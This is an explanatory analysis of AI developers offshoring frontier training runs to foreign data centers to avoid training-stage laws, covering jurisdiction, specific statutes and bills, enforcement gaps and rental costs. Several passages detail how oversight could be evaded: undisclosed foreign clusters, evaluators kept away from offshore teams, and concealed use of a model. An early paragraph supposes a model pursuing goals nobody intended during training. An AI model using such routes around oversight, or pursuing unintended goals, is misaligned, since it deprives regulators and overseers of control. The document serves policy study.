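# Offshoring large AI training runs to foreign data centers to avoid training-stage rules

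## Training-stage rules and the ways a state can reach a training run abroad

Offshoring an AI training run means carrying it out in a data center outside the country whose rules the developer would otherwise face. A training run is the long computation that turns data into a working AI model. Training-stage rules are laws that place duties on a developer when that computation takes place, whether or not the developer releases the model. If developers could avoid these rules by renting computers in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, the rules would bind only the companies that stayed at home. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments might regulate AI through the chips it needs, calls such moves "regulatory flight" and treats it as an open question which rules are most exposed to them.

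### Training and deployment

The models at issue are networks of simple processing units. Their behavior depends on numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between the units. During training, the model works through examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing power, involves feeding the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Some developers use their own chips and others rent them. Post-training then refines the model and needs less computing power. Deployment follows when the company puts the finished system to use, among its own staff or with outside customers.

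A training run produces a file of numbers that a company can send anywhere, so a model trained in Malaysia can answer customers from a data center in Ohio. Brookings (2026), in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, noted that training depends far less on location than inference, the work of answering users' queries, which is faster when the chips are near the users. Training-stage rules therefore cover the part of the process that is easier to move.

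The boundary between the stages can be unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A developer could therefore pre-train a model abroad and do the rest at home. Whether a training-stage rule then applied would depend on what the law counts as training.

### Why some rules apply before release

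Most products are tested for safety before sale, as cars are in crash tests and medical devices in clinical trials, because the danger falls mainly on the buyer. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this approach misses much of the danger from powerful AI, because a model can harm outsiders even if a company only possesses it or uses it internally. A thief might take the weights, an employee might secretly misuse the model, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly during training.

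The argument is that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can stop the risks from a model's use by withdrawing the model from public service or telling its staff to stop using it. But if it ends a training run, the weights remain and someone may steal them. The company could delete them, but it would lose an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars. METR considered testing before release probably necessary, but it objected to treating an unreleased model as safe.

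A recent case gives the argument some weight. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a California developer, used a model named Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7. Internal testing showed that the model could find flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic's account of this work, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), gives the model's skill at developing such attacks as a primary reason for offering it to selected partners and not to the general public. According to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not set out to produce this skill, which arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior. A legal duty that began only with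 general release would not have applied to the model.

This private period varies in length. Delaney and colleagues put it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5, they could establish only that outside evaluators had the model for three weeks before its launch, and OpenAI may have used it internally for longer.

The Mythos case arguably supports rules on internal use rather than on training itself, since Anthropic found the danger in a model it had already trained. Laws in California and New York address internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models discusses it. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that the word "deploy" in most of the legal texts it examined could cover more than public release. The distinction matters for offshoring because a company that trains a model abroad and brings the weights back for its staff in San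 Francisco would still be subject to a rule on internal use. A duty that arises at the start of training would not apply to that company unless the law extended to runs abroad.

Governments may also add rules that apply before a model is released. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed U.S. legislation that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their successors. Rules like these would slow developers down, which is a stronger reason to move training abroad than a duty to file a document.

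### The parties to an offshore run

An offshore run involves five parties: the developer, the cloud operator that runs the data center and rents out its computing power, the owner of the chips, the chip maker, and the host country. One company may fill several of these roles. An operator often owns its chips, for example, but it may lease them from an investor.

A home government has the most power over the developer. It can fine the company, question its staff and sue it in local courts. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes what more the U.S. executive could do if a leading developer tried to relocate entirely. The executive could forbid the export of the company's chips. It could also freeze money and stop the transfer of weights under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president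 block transactions with a foreign element after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Banks and cloud companies that helped with the move would also face penalties. Redwood concludes that leaving would be close to impossible.

That conclusion applies only partly to a rented cluster. A company that rents chips abroad for four months keeps its headquarters, staff and bank accounts in the United States, so the government keeps all its legal powers over the company. However, Redwood's forecast also depends on political will, and it assumes a highly publicized exit. A rental contract might attract little notice. The powers are also federal. If the developer wants to avoid a California statute that the president dislikes, the president has no reason to use emergency powers to defend it.

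The home government can also compel the cloud operator if the operator is one of its own companies. This is common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collected public reports on 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that 18 percent had American operators, but those projects drew 48 percent of the investment. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024 and the study could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment. An operator in this position may also face contradictory demands from the host and home governments, a problem that *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) raises about rules that would make cloud companies check on AI developers. On November 20, 2026, President Trump suggested a blunter use of the home government's power over its own companies when he threatened "a tremendous tax" on U.S. companies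 that build data centers in other countries. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reported that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials. Such a tax would not apply to a cluster that an Emirati company already owns and runs.

Control over the chips matters more when the operator is foreign. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on earlier research to separate three levels of control over computing power: the territory where it sits, the nationality of the cloud provider, and the nationality of the company that supplies the chips. The United States has strong control at the third level because American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. It can order a U.S. chip maker not to ship, or to ship only on conditions. A foreign buyer that already has the chips is harder to compel, but if it wants the next generation,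 it has a reason to respect the conditions on the chips it already has.

The host country has the most direct power over a training run because its officials can enter the building, but other governments can only bargain with the host. Brookings warned that host governments may have legal authority to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, and it listed theft of model weights among the risks of overseas sites. Training offshore may therefore increase the risk of theft, which METR gives as a reason to regulate before release. Some hosts also compete for data centers with subsidies and quick permits, which may make them slow to police a cluster on another country's behalf.

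### Grounds of authority

A state needs a legal basis for applying its law to events abroad. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for judges, distinguishes a state's power to make law from its courts' power to hear a case and its power to enforce the result. The power to make law extends well beyond a country's borders, but enforcement is mainly territorial. U.S. agents may not investigate or make arrests in another country without its consent, and a U.S. court cannot seize property there to satisfy a judgment. A U.S. statute could therefore cover a training run in Malaysia even if U.S. inspectors had no right to enter the data center. The government could still collect a fine from the developer's assets in the United States.

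Five grounds bear on an offshore run, and each supports a different tool.

| Ground | What it covers in an offshore run | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The data center and the people who work in it | Enforcement by the host country |
| Nationality | A developer and staff who are the home state's nationals | Controls on what nationals do abroad |
| Effects at home | Foreign conduct that causes harm in the home state | Cloud know-your-customer duties, in part |
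| Control of an exported item | Chips, and the companies that own or use them | Export controls, with location verification as a check |
| Control of market entry | A model that a company wants to sell in the home state | Conditions on entry, like those that drug regulators set for foreign trials |

Territorial jurisdiction mostly favors the host state, but the home state may have some basis for it too. If engineers in San Francisco start the run and supervise it over a network, part of the conduct takes place in California. A law about directing a training run, rather than housing one, could then rest on ordinary territorial jurisdiction.

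Nationality is a state's most secure legal basis for regulating a domestic developer's training run abroad. A state may regulate its own nationals anywhere, a principle the American Society of International Law describes as widely accepted, and the United States relies on it for taxes and some trade sanctions. The principle is harder to apply to companies, because U.S. statutes differ on whether a company's nationality depends on its place of incorporation, its principal place of business, or both. A developer might therefore try to place the run in a new foreign subsidiary.

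The effects ground dates back to at least 1911, when the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may punish acts outside its borders if they were intended to cause harm within it and did so. H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a page in an open legal casebook, reprints the current American restatement of the law, which recognizes authority over conduct with a "substantial effect" inside the territory. This ground fits a training run awkwardly, because the model's effect at home is only a risk until someone steals or uses it, and the developer does not intend the harm. It also fits loosely with know-your-customer duties, which oblige cloud companies to identify the customers who rent their chips. Such a duty binds the operator through its nationality or its presence in the country, and possible effects at home only explain why the state wants to know who the customers are.

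Control of exports and control of market entry are both based on territory, though neither is on lawyers' standard list of grounds for jurisdiction. A state decides what may leave the country, and it may attach conditions that still apply to the item abroad. The U.S. Commerce Department did this in November 2026 with a rule on sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in other countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A state's claim to this authority is more contentious when it covers goods that foreigners made abroad with the state's technology.

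A state can also reach a training run abroad by setting conditions on market entry. The preamble to the EU's AI Act states that the law should also apply to providers in other countries when they intend the output of their systems for use in the Union, partly to prevent circumvention. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to avoid AI rules, quotes the passage. Such a condition requires no inspector in the host country, because the developer must come to the regulator. But it takes effect late, when the developer seeks to enter the market, and it doesn't cover a model that the company keeps to itself.

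Even where a ground for jurisdiction exists, a legislature has to write its law to apply abroad. U.S. courts presume that most statutes apply only within the country. The principles of jurisdiction apply to every level of American government, so California, like Congress, may invoke them within the limits of the U.S. Constitution.

### Two cases with one cluster

A local company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, or in Abu Dhabi could own a cluster of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips and rent them out.

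A San Francisco developer might rent a foreign cluster to avoid a safety rule at home, though this is mostly hypothetical. Chinese developers have rented clusters abroad on a large scale because U.S. export controls prevent them from importing the clusters' chips into China. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were doing parts of their large training runs offshore, and that the rules at the time allowed them to lease chips in foreign-owned facilities. The United States moved to restrict this remote access in November 2026.

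The Chinese case is good evidence that engineers can conduct large training runs from another country and that operators abroad will rent to them. It is much weaker evidence about how many American developers would go, because the Chinese company goes abroad for chips that it cannot lawfully import. The California company can rent the same chips in the United States and would gain only freedom from a rule by leaving.

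The legal positions are also nearly opposite. In the Chinese case, the United States made the rule but cannot claim jurisdiction over the developer as a national, so it has to act through the chips, their maker and sometimes the operator. In the California case, the law can reach the developer itself, its executives and its money. A Chinese company's success in renting abroad is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an American company that tried it.

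A tool that stopped the Chinese company would not necessarily stop the Californian one. Suppose the export license for the Abu Dhabi cluster forbids Chinese customers, and a technical check confirms that every chip is where the license requires. The California developer could rent all 100,000 chips without breaching the license, and the chips would still pass the check.

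## Which rules are triggered by training, and whether the location of the run matters

A San Francisco developer that rents the Abu Dhabi cluster escapes few legal duties by training abroad. Most of the duties apply to a company that trains a very large model, and legislators have usually left the place of training out of the definition. Training offshore does make a smaller group of duties harder to enforce, namely those that depend on the data center building or on a run in progress.

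### The triggers

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry, to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models had to report "ongoing or planned activities" in training, the security around those activities and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter. The rule would have applied to companies organized under U.S. law and to their foreign branches, so an American company would have had to report a run in Johor, Malaysia. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary might not have had to. President Trump revoked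 the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never completed the rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Because starting a run with the intent to pass that threshold is enough, a company comes under the act on the first day of training. No clause concerns where the training takes place. The definition also doesn't specify what connection to California a developer must have. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) addressed its advice to companies that do business in the state, and a developer headquartered in San Francisco clearly qualifies.

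New York's RAISE Act contains a clause on place. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's text. They passed the amendments in early 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature first passed covered only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State." Any one of the three is enough, so the clause covers a model trained in Malaysia and offered to users in Manhattan. It does not cover a model trained in Texas and kept out of New York, so a developer could avoid the clause without leaving the United States.

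The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk." The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, companies should estimate the total before the main training run, so a notice can fall due while the model is still in training. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. But the act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, and it exempts research and development before that point. Training in Abu Dhabi therefore doesn't exempt a company that plans to sell in Europe, and a company with no such plans probably owes no notice even if it trains in Frankfurt.

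The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a pending bill, would create a federal trigger in the United States. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model." This definition, too, applies wherever the run takes place. An American company that pays an Emirati operator for four months of computing is engaging in foreign commerce, so offshoring helps bring it within the definition.

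The House bill's definition of a frontier model is looser than California's in one respect. It requires that the model be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" and that it "was trained" above the threshold. A company in the middle of its first large run could argue that no such model exists yet. That argument would work equally well for a run in Texas or Abu Dhabi. California's drafters dealt with this problem by counting the computing power a developer intends to use, but the House bill has no such provision.

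The federal wording may also become the only American wording. A clause in the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in the areas the bill covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as targets of that clause.

### Duties that follow the company

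A company that "has trained" one frontier model remains a frontier developer afterwards. If it trained that model in Ohio, moving its next run to Johor would not remove any of its existing obligations. Only a company about to cross the threshold for the first time could try to avoid that status by training abroad.

Most of the resulting duties concern documents. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident threatens someone's life. The state may seek up to $1 million for each violation. The FRONTIER Act would add registration and a yearly audit by an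 independent third party, and would shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. Staff in San Francisco can prepare all these documents wherever the chips are, and the government can sue the company at home if they are missing or false.

A developer also cannot get below the thresholds by dividing the work between countries. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add the computing used for the original run to the developer's later fine-tuning, so pre-training in Malaysia and post-training in California count toward one total. The House bill also has revenue tests and spending thresholds, which are $1 billion on AI development over three years for "large" developers and $10 billion for "very large" ones. Spending in foreign commerce counts, so the rent on the Abu Dhabi cluster would push a company toward the stricter tier.

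A new foreign subsidiary has a better chance of avoiding the rules. It would still have difficulty in California, because the state's act combines the revenues of companies that are "directly or indirectly" under common control, and a parent that orders the run has arguably initiated it. The FRONTIER Act also combines affiliates, but read literally, its definition covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary." A subsidiary that the parent owns directly might therefore fall outside the definition, whether foreign or domestic. This looks like a drafting error that a committee could fix with a few words.

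The laws also differ in which incidents at a foreign site a developer would have to report. Suppose a thief copies the weights from the Johor cluster. Under the FRONTIER Act, any unauthorized access to the weights is a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer might not have to report it to California. Even the stricter federal deadline would start only when the developer learned of the theft, and the developer might have to rely on the foreign operator to report it.

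### Duties that need the site or the live run

Other duties depend on access to a data center or on the power to interrupt training. SB 53 contains very few such duties. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have required developers to have safety and security protocols before training began and to be able to shut a model down. A developer could have written the protocols in its home country, but it would have needed the data center operator's cooperation to guarantee a shutdown on rented foreign machines.

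Responsibility for security is divided in the same way. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and a developer that ignores its own description breaks the law. The developer has the legal duty, but at a rented site the operator employs the guards and maintenance staff and controls the locks. American authorities can question those people and obtain a warrant if the site is in Ohio, but if it is in Abu Dhabi, the authorities would have to rely on the developer's contract with the operator or on help from the Emirati government.

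The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, and give it access to the records, staff and systems it needs. The assessor would report at least every six months. Because the developer's engineers direct an offshore run over a network, an assessor could read the same logs as them in San Francisco, but could not confirm from there that the logs covered every machine. The bill gives the assessor no right to enter a foreign operator's data center. The assessor would have to report any material limit on its access, but the U.S. government would have no means of opening the site.

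An order to stop training is the most demanding case. Under section 8 of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, then a renewable final order for 90 days. An order would take effect when the government served it on the developer. It would also cover later models built from the same weights, so the developer could not send a copy to another country and continue fine-tuning there.

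If the developer obeys the order, the data center's location makes no difference, since the developer's engineers can stop the run remotely. If it refuses, the bill allows a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $900 million for a single violation over a 90-day order. People who willfully break an order could face up to ten years in prison. The order would also bind anyone with actual notice of it who "acts in concert or participation" with the developer, which on paper includes an Emirati cloud operator. An American judge could force a cloud company in Ohio to switch off the machines, but could not send marshals to do so in Abu Dhabi. The government could still punish the developer, but it would have less power to stop the run itself.

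The speed of enforcement also matters, because pre-training lasts only weeks or months. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that under the draft the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model, and the court would decide every question without deference to the department. A training run could finish before the court ruled. If the evidence were in another country, the department would probably need longer to prepare its petition.

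### Amodei's proposals

The legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would place more duties on the run itself. Lifland (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Companies would assess risks "each time they commence training or internal deployment" of a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block both releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Five months earlier, Amodei had asked for government power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and the November proposal extends that power to training.

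A company would have to prepare the written risk assessment whether it started a run in Johor or Ohio, unless Congress limited the duty to domestic runs. The power to block training would have the same weakness abroad as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. It would work against a developer that feared the penalties, but the government would need the host country's help to stop one that did not.

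Whether embedded evaluators could monitor a foreign run is less obvious, because their access would depend on what the employees around them could see. If the San Francisco staff ran the foreign cluster, the evaluators could watch the run from the same office. They could not if the company gave the work to a separate team in Abu Dhabi or rented another cluster without telling them. A law could require companies to disclose every cluster and give evaluators access to foreign teams, but someone would still have to find any cluster a company did not disclose.

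Amodei also proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. This would restrict use after training, and it would bind the company on any chips in any country. It would be hard to check, because outsiders would need to know when training ended and what the finished model was doing afterwards, and a company could hide both in a foreign data center. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment, covering the first 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls it hopelessly inadequate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow over time.

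The longer wait would give developers a stronger motive to cheat than any duty to file reports would. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days, if it applied to every improvement in a model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The forecasting model behind these figures has wide uncertainty, but a developer in a close race would value two months highly. Training in Malaysia would not be enough to gain that time, because the wait would still apply to the developer. The developer would also have to conceal the model's use.

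Amodei's position on state law would also leave more triggers in force than the FRONTIER Act would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Hashim reported that Anthropic's October draft would have overridden the state frontier laws, though the company said after the leak that it would revise that language.

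### A trigger at entry into commerce

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would impose requirements that don't depend on where a model is trained. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill, known as the Secure AI Act or S.5061, on July 21, 2026. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, a company would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The company would also have to enter the model in a public registry.

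The bill covers models based on what they can do, with no threshold for computing power, so a regulator would not need to know how large the training run was or where it took place. A model trained in Abu Dhabi by an Emirati company would be treated like one trained in Ohio if both companies wanted American customers. A company that withheld access could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. But the agency could only advise, and could not refuse approval or order changes.

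Like other conditions on market entry, this one takes effect late and may not cover a model that a company does not release. If the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview had counted as entry into commerce, the agency might have gained access only after Anthropic had used the model internally for three weeks.

| Rule | Trigger | Party bound | Effect of moving the run abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked January 2025) | Developing, or intending to develop, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Companies; under the proposed BIS rule, U.S. persons and foreign branches | None for a U.S. company; a foreign subsidiary might have escaped |
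| SB 53 (in force) | Having trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | The developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | None on the paper duties; the state has less ability to check site security |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's, with a link to New York | The developer | None if the model is deployed or operating in New York |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Passing 10^25 FLOP, or knowing that the model will | Providers that place models on the EU market | None |
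| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Having trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Entities in interstate or foreign commerce | None on registration, frameworks and reports; site checks and stop orders become weaker |
| Amodei's proposals | The start of training or internal use; a waiting period after training | Frontier AI companies | Duties could remain, but evaluators may miss a foreign team or cluster |
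| Secure AI Act (bill) | Entry into interstate or foreign commerce | Providers of covered models | None |

### What is left to evade

A developer that moves only its chips abroad might still train without being noticed. The FRONTIER Act's registration form would make this somewhat easier, because a company would have to list its owners, its principal place of business and its U.S. offices, but not the data centers where it trains. The revoked executive order was stricter, requiring companies to report the existence and location of very large computing clusters as well. The proposed federal rule on cloud customers would not have filled this reporting gap, because it concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies.

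California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. In doing so, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers and models the law covers. The number of arithmetic operations used in a training run is hard to verify from outside even when the data center is in California. The state has even less evidence when a foreign company owns the machines and keeps the electricity bills.

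The penalty for failing to register is also small. The FRONTIER Act sets it at $10,000 a day, or about $1.2 million for a four-month run, and it would apply only to companies that had already spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Penalties for other violations would be much larger, such as up to $1 million a day for failing to report an incident, but the government could impose any of these penalties only if it found out about the violation.

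The developer's own staff are the most likely source of that information. A large run involves many people, and most of them would remain in San Francisco if the company moved only the computing. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations to the state attorney general, and the law's duties still apply when the chips are elsewhere. A company could reduce this exposure by moving the team abroad too, but it would then be relocating part of its business as well as the computing.

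Moving the whole company abroad would avoid more rules than moving only the training run, but not all of them. A developer with headquarters in Abu Dhabi that sold its models to Americans would still operate in the foreign commerce of the United States, so the FRONTIER Act could cover it. The Secure AI Act and the EU's rules would apply when it entered the markets they cover. To escape all these rules, the developer would have to give up its American and European customers as well as its American base. Redwood Research's doubts about leaving the United States would apply fully to such a move.

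## What it costs and takes to move a frontier training run abroad

A developer that keeps its company in San Francisco and moves only the training abroad can send most of what it needs over a network, but it has to find a large cluster of linked chips there, with the electricity to run them, that nobody else is using. Such clusters are scarce outside the United States, and waiting for one can cost a developer more than renting it.

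### Run time and rent

The length of a training run depends on four numbers:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from one another and sometimes break down.

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be five times the threshold in California's SB 53. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, so this run would be almost eight times as large. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, the run would need 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 347 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish in 145 days, and at $2 per chip-hour the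 rent would be about $690 million.

Newer chips shorten the run but barely change its cost. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates data center sizes from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The chip counts in its *AI data centers updates* imply that one B300, a recent Nvidia chip, is about as powerful as 2.5 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 B300s would therefore finish the same run in 58 days.

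Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks the rental prices that cloud companies post on their websites. SemiAnalysis, which also helps AI companies find chips to rent, gives the price of one-year contracts in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). That price is closer to what large customers pay.

| Chip and price | Price per chip-hour | Days on 100,000 chips | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
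| H100, round figure | $2.00 | 145 | $690 million |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 145 | $820 million |
| H100, posted median for its generation, November 2026 | $1.60 | 145 | $560 million |
| B300, posted median for the newest chips, November 2026 | $5.45 | 58 | $760 million |

The posted medians are rough guides because each covers several kinds of chip. The B300's group includes a gaming card, which probably pulls the median down. Prices can also go far higher when supply is short. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s, which are about as fast as B300s according to Epoch AI. At that price the run would cost about $1.9 billion.

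The developer would pay nearly all this rent in Texas too, so only the difference between the two places counts as a cost of offshoring. That difference is probably small. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. They cite Bank of America's estimate that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost, and this equipment has similar prices worldwide. In their model, before accounting for the risk of war, a site in the United Arab Emirates was worth only 3.5 percent more over its life than one in the United States.

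### Electricity, data and staff

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, so it uses about 486,000 megawatt-hours in 145 days. A difference of $10 per megawatt-hour between two countries changes the run's electricity bill by about $5 million, or 0.7 percent of the rent. At the 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for the United States, the whole electricity bill is about $36 million. Electricity prices are therefore a weak reason to choose Abu Dhabi, where power is cheap, or to avoid Germany, where it is expensive.

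The supply of power matters more than its price. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of electricity costs a 100-megawatt American site $441 million over its life, while opening a year late costs $543 million. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now." A developer that rents an existing cluster avoids the wait for power because the operator already has it.

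Developers can move a training run's data abroad quickly. During training, they regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers the training algorithm needs to resume. For a model with one trillion weights, at about 14 bytes each, a checkpoint is 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link moves it in about 19 minutes. The finished weights alone, at two bytes each, would take under three minutes. A training set of 50 trillion tokens, or word fragments, at roughly four bytes each would take about four and a half hours. Video would take longer, but even a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes, would take less than a day.

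The network inside the cluster has to be much faster, because the chips exchange results constantly. Rahman puts the standard for connections between servers in modern data centers at more than 400 gigabits per second. A developer therefore needs chips that the operator has already wired together. A site's total chip count can overstate how many are, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them.

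Moving a training run abroad requires few people to relocate. According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies with large leases usually take "bare metal" machines, which means the operator supplies the hardware and the customer's own engineers install and run the software. Those engineers can work from San Francisco while local technicians replace failed parts. The developer might send a small team to get the cluster running, which would cost very little compared with the rent. Safety concerns could make it harder to send even a small team. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some data center developers in the Middle East changed their rules on in-person work after war broke out between the United States and Iran in early 2026.

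### Large clusters outside the United States

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving roughly 18 percent for all other countries combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures the power of all AI chips in H100s. If the same shares apply, about 3 million of these are outside both countries. That would be enough for thirty clusters of 100,000, but a training run needs its chips together, and these are spread across many owners and places.

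American companies also own much of the AI computing power abroad. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a developer leased a European cluster from one of them, American authorities could still compel the operator.

The five data centers with the most computing power are all in the United States. The main exception to American dominance is a site in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that it has 584,000 H100-equivalents, 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $17.9 billion. It recently ranked fifth in the world by power on Epoch AI's list, until Meta's Prometheus site overtook it. In the table below, the Emirati entry comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), and the Norwegian and Australian entries come from a copy of Epoch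 AI's data that Globaia (2026) published. The last column shows the formula's result for the whole site at 40 percent utilization.

| Country | Site | Status in late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Days for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2, Memphis | Operating | 1,475,000 | 10 |
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | Operating | 584,000 | 25 |
| Norway | CoreWeave Norway | Operating | 51,000 | 285 |
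| Australia | Southgate Melbourne | Operating | 46,000 | 311 |
| United Arab Emirates | OpenAI Stargate UAE | Under construction, full size in early 2028 | 2,021,000 | 7 |

A developer probably could not get a whole site, because operators often divide sites among several customers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives each of its power estimates an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and says that its database misses many smaller sites.

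In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seemed to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. They knew of no major concentration of AI chips operating in Italy or South Korea.

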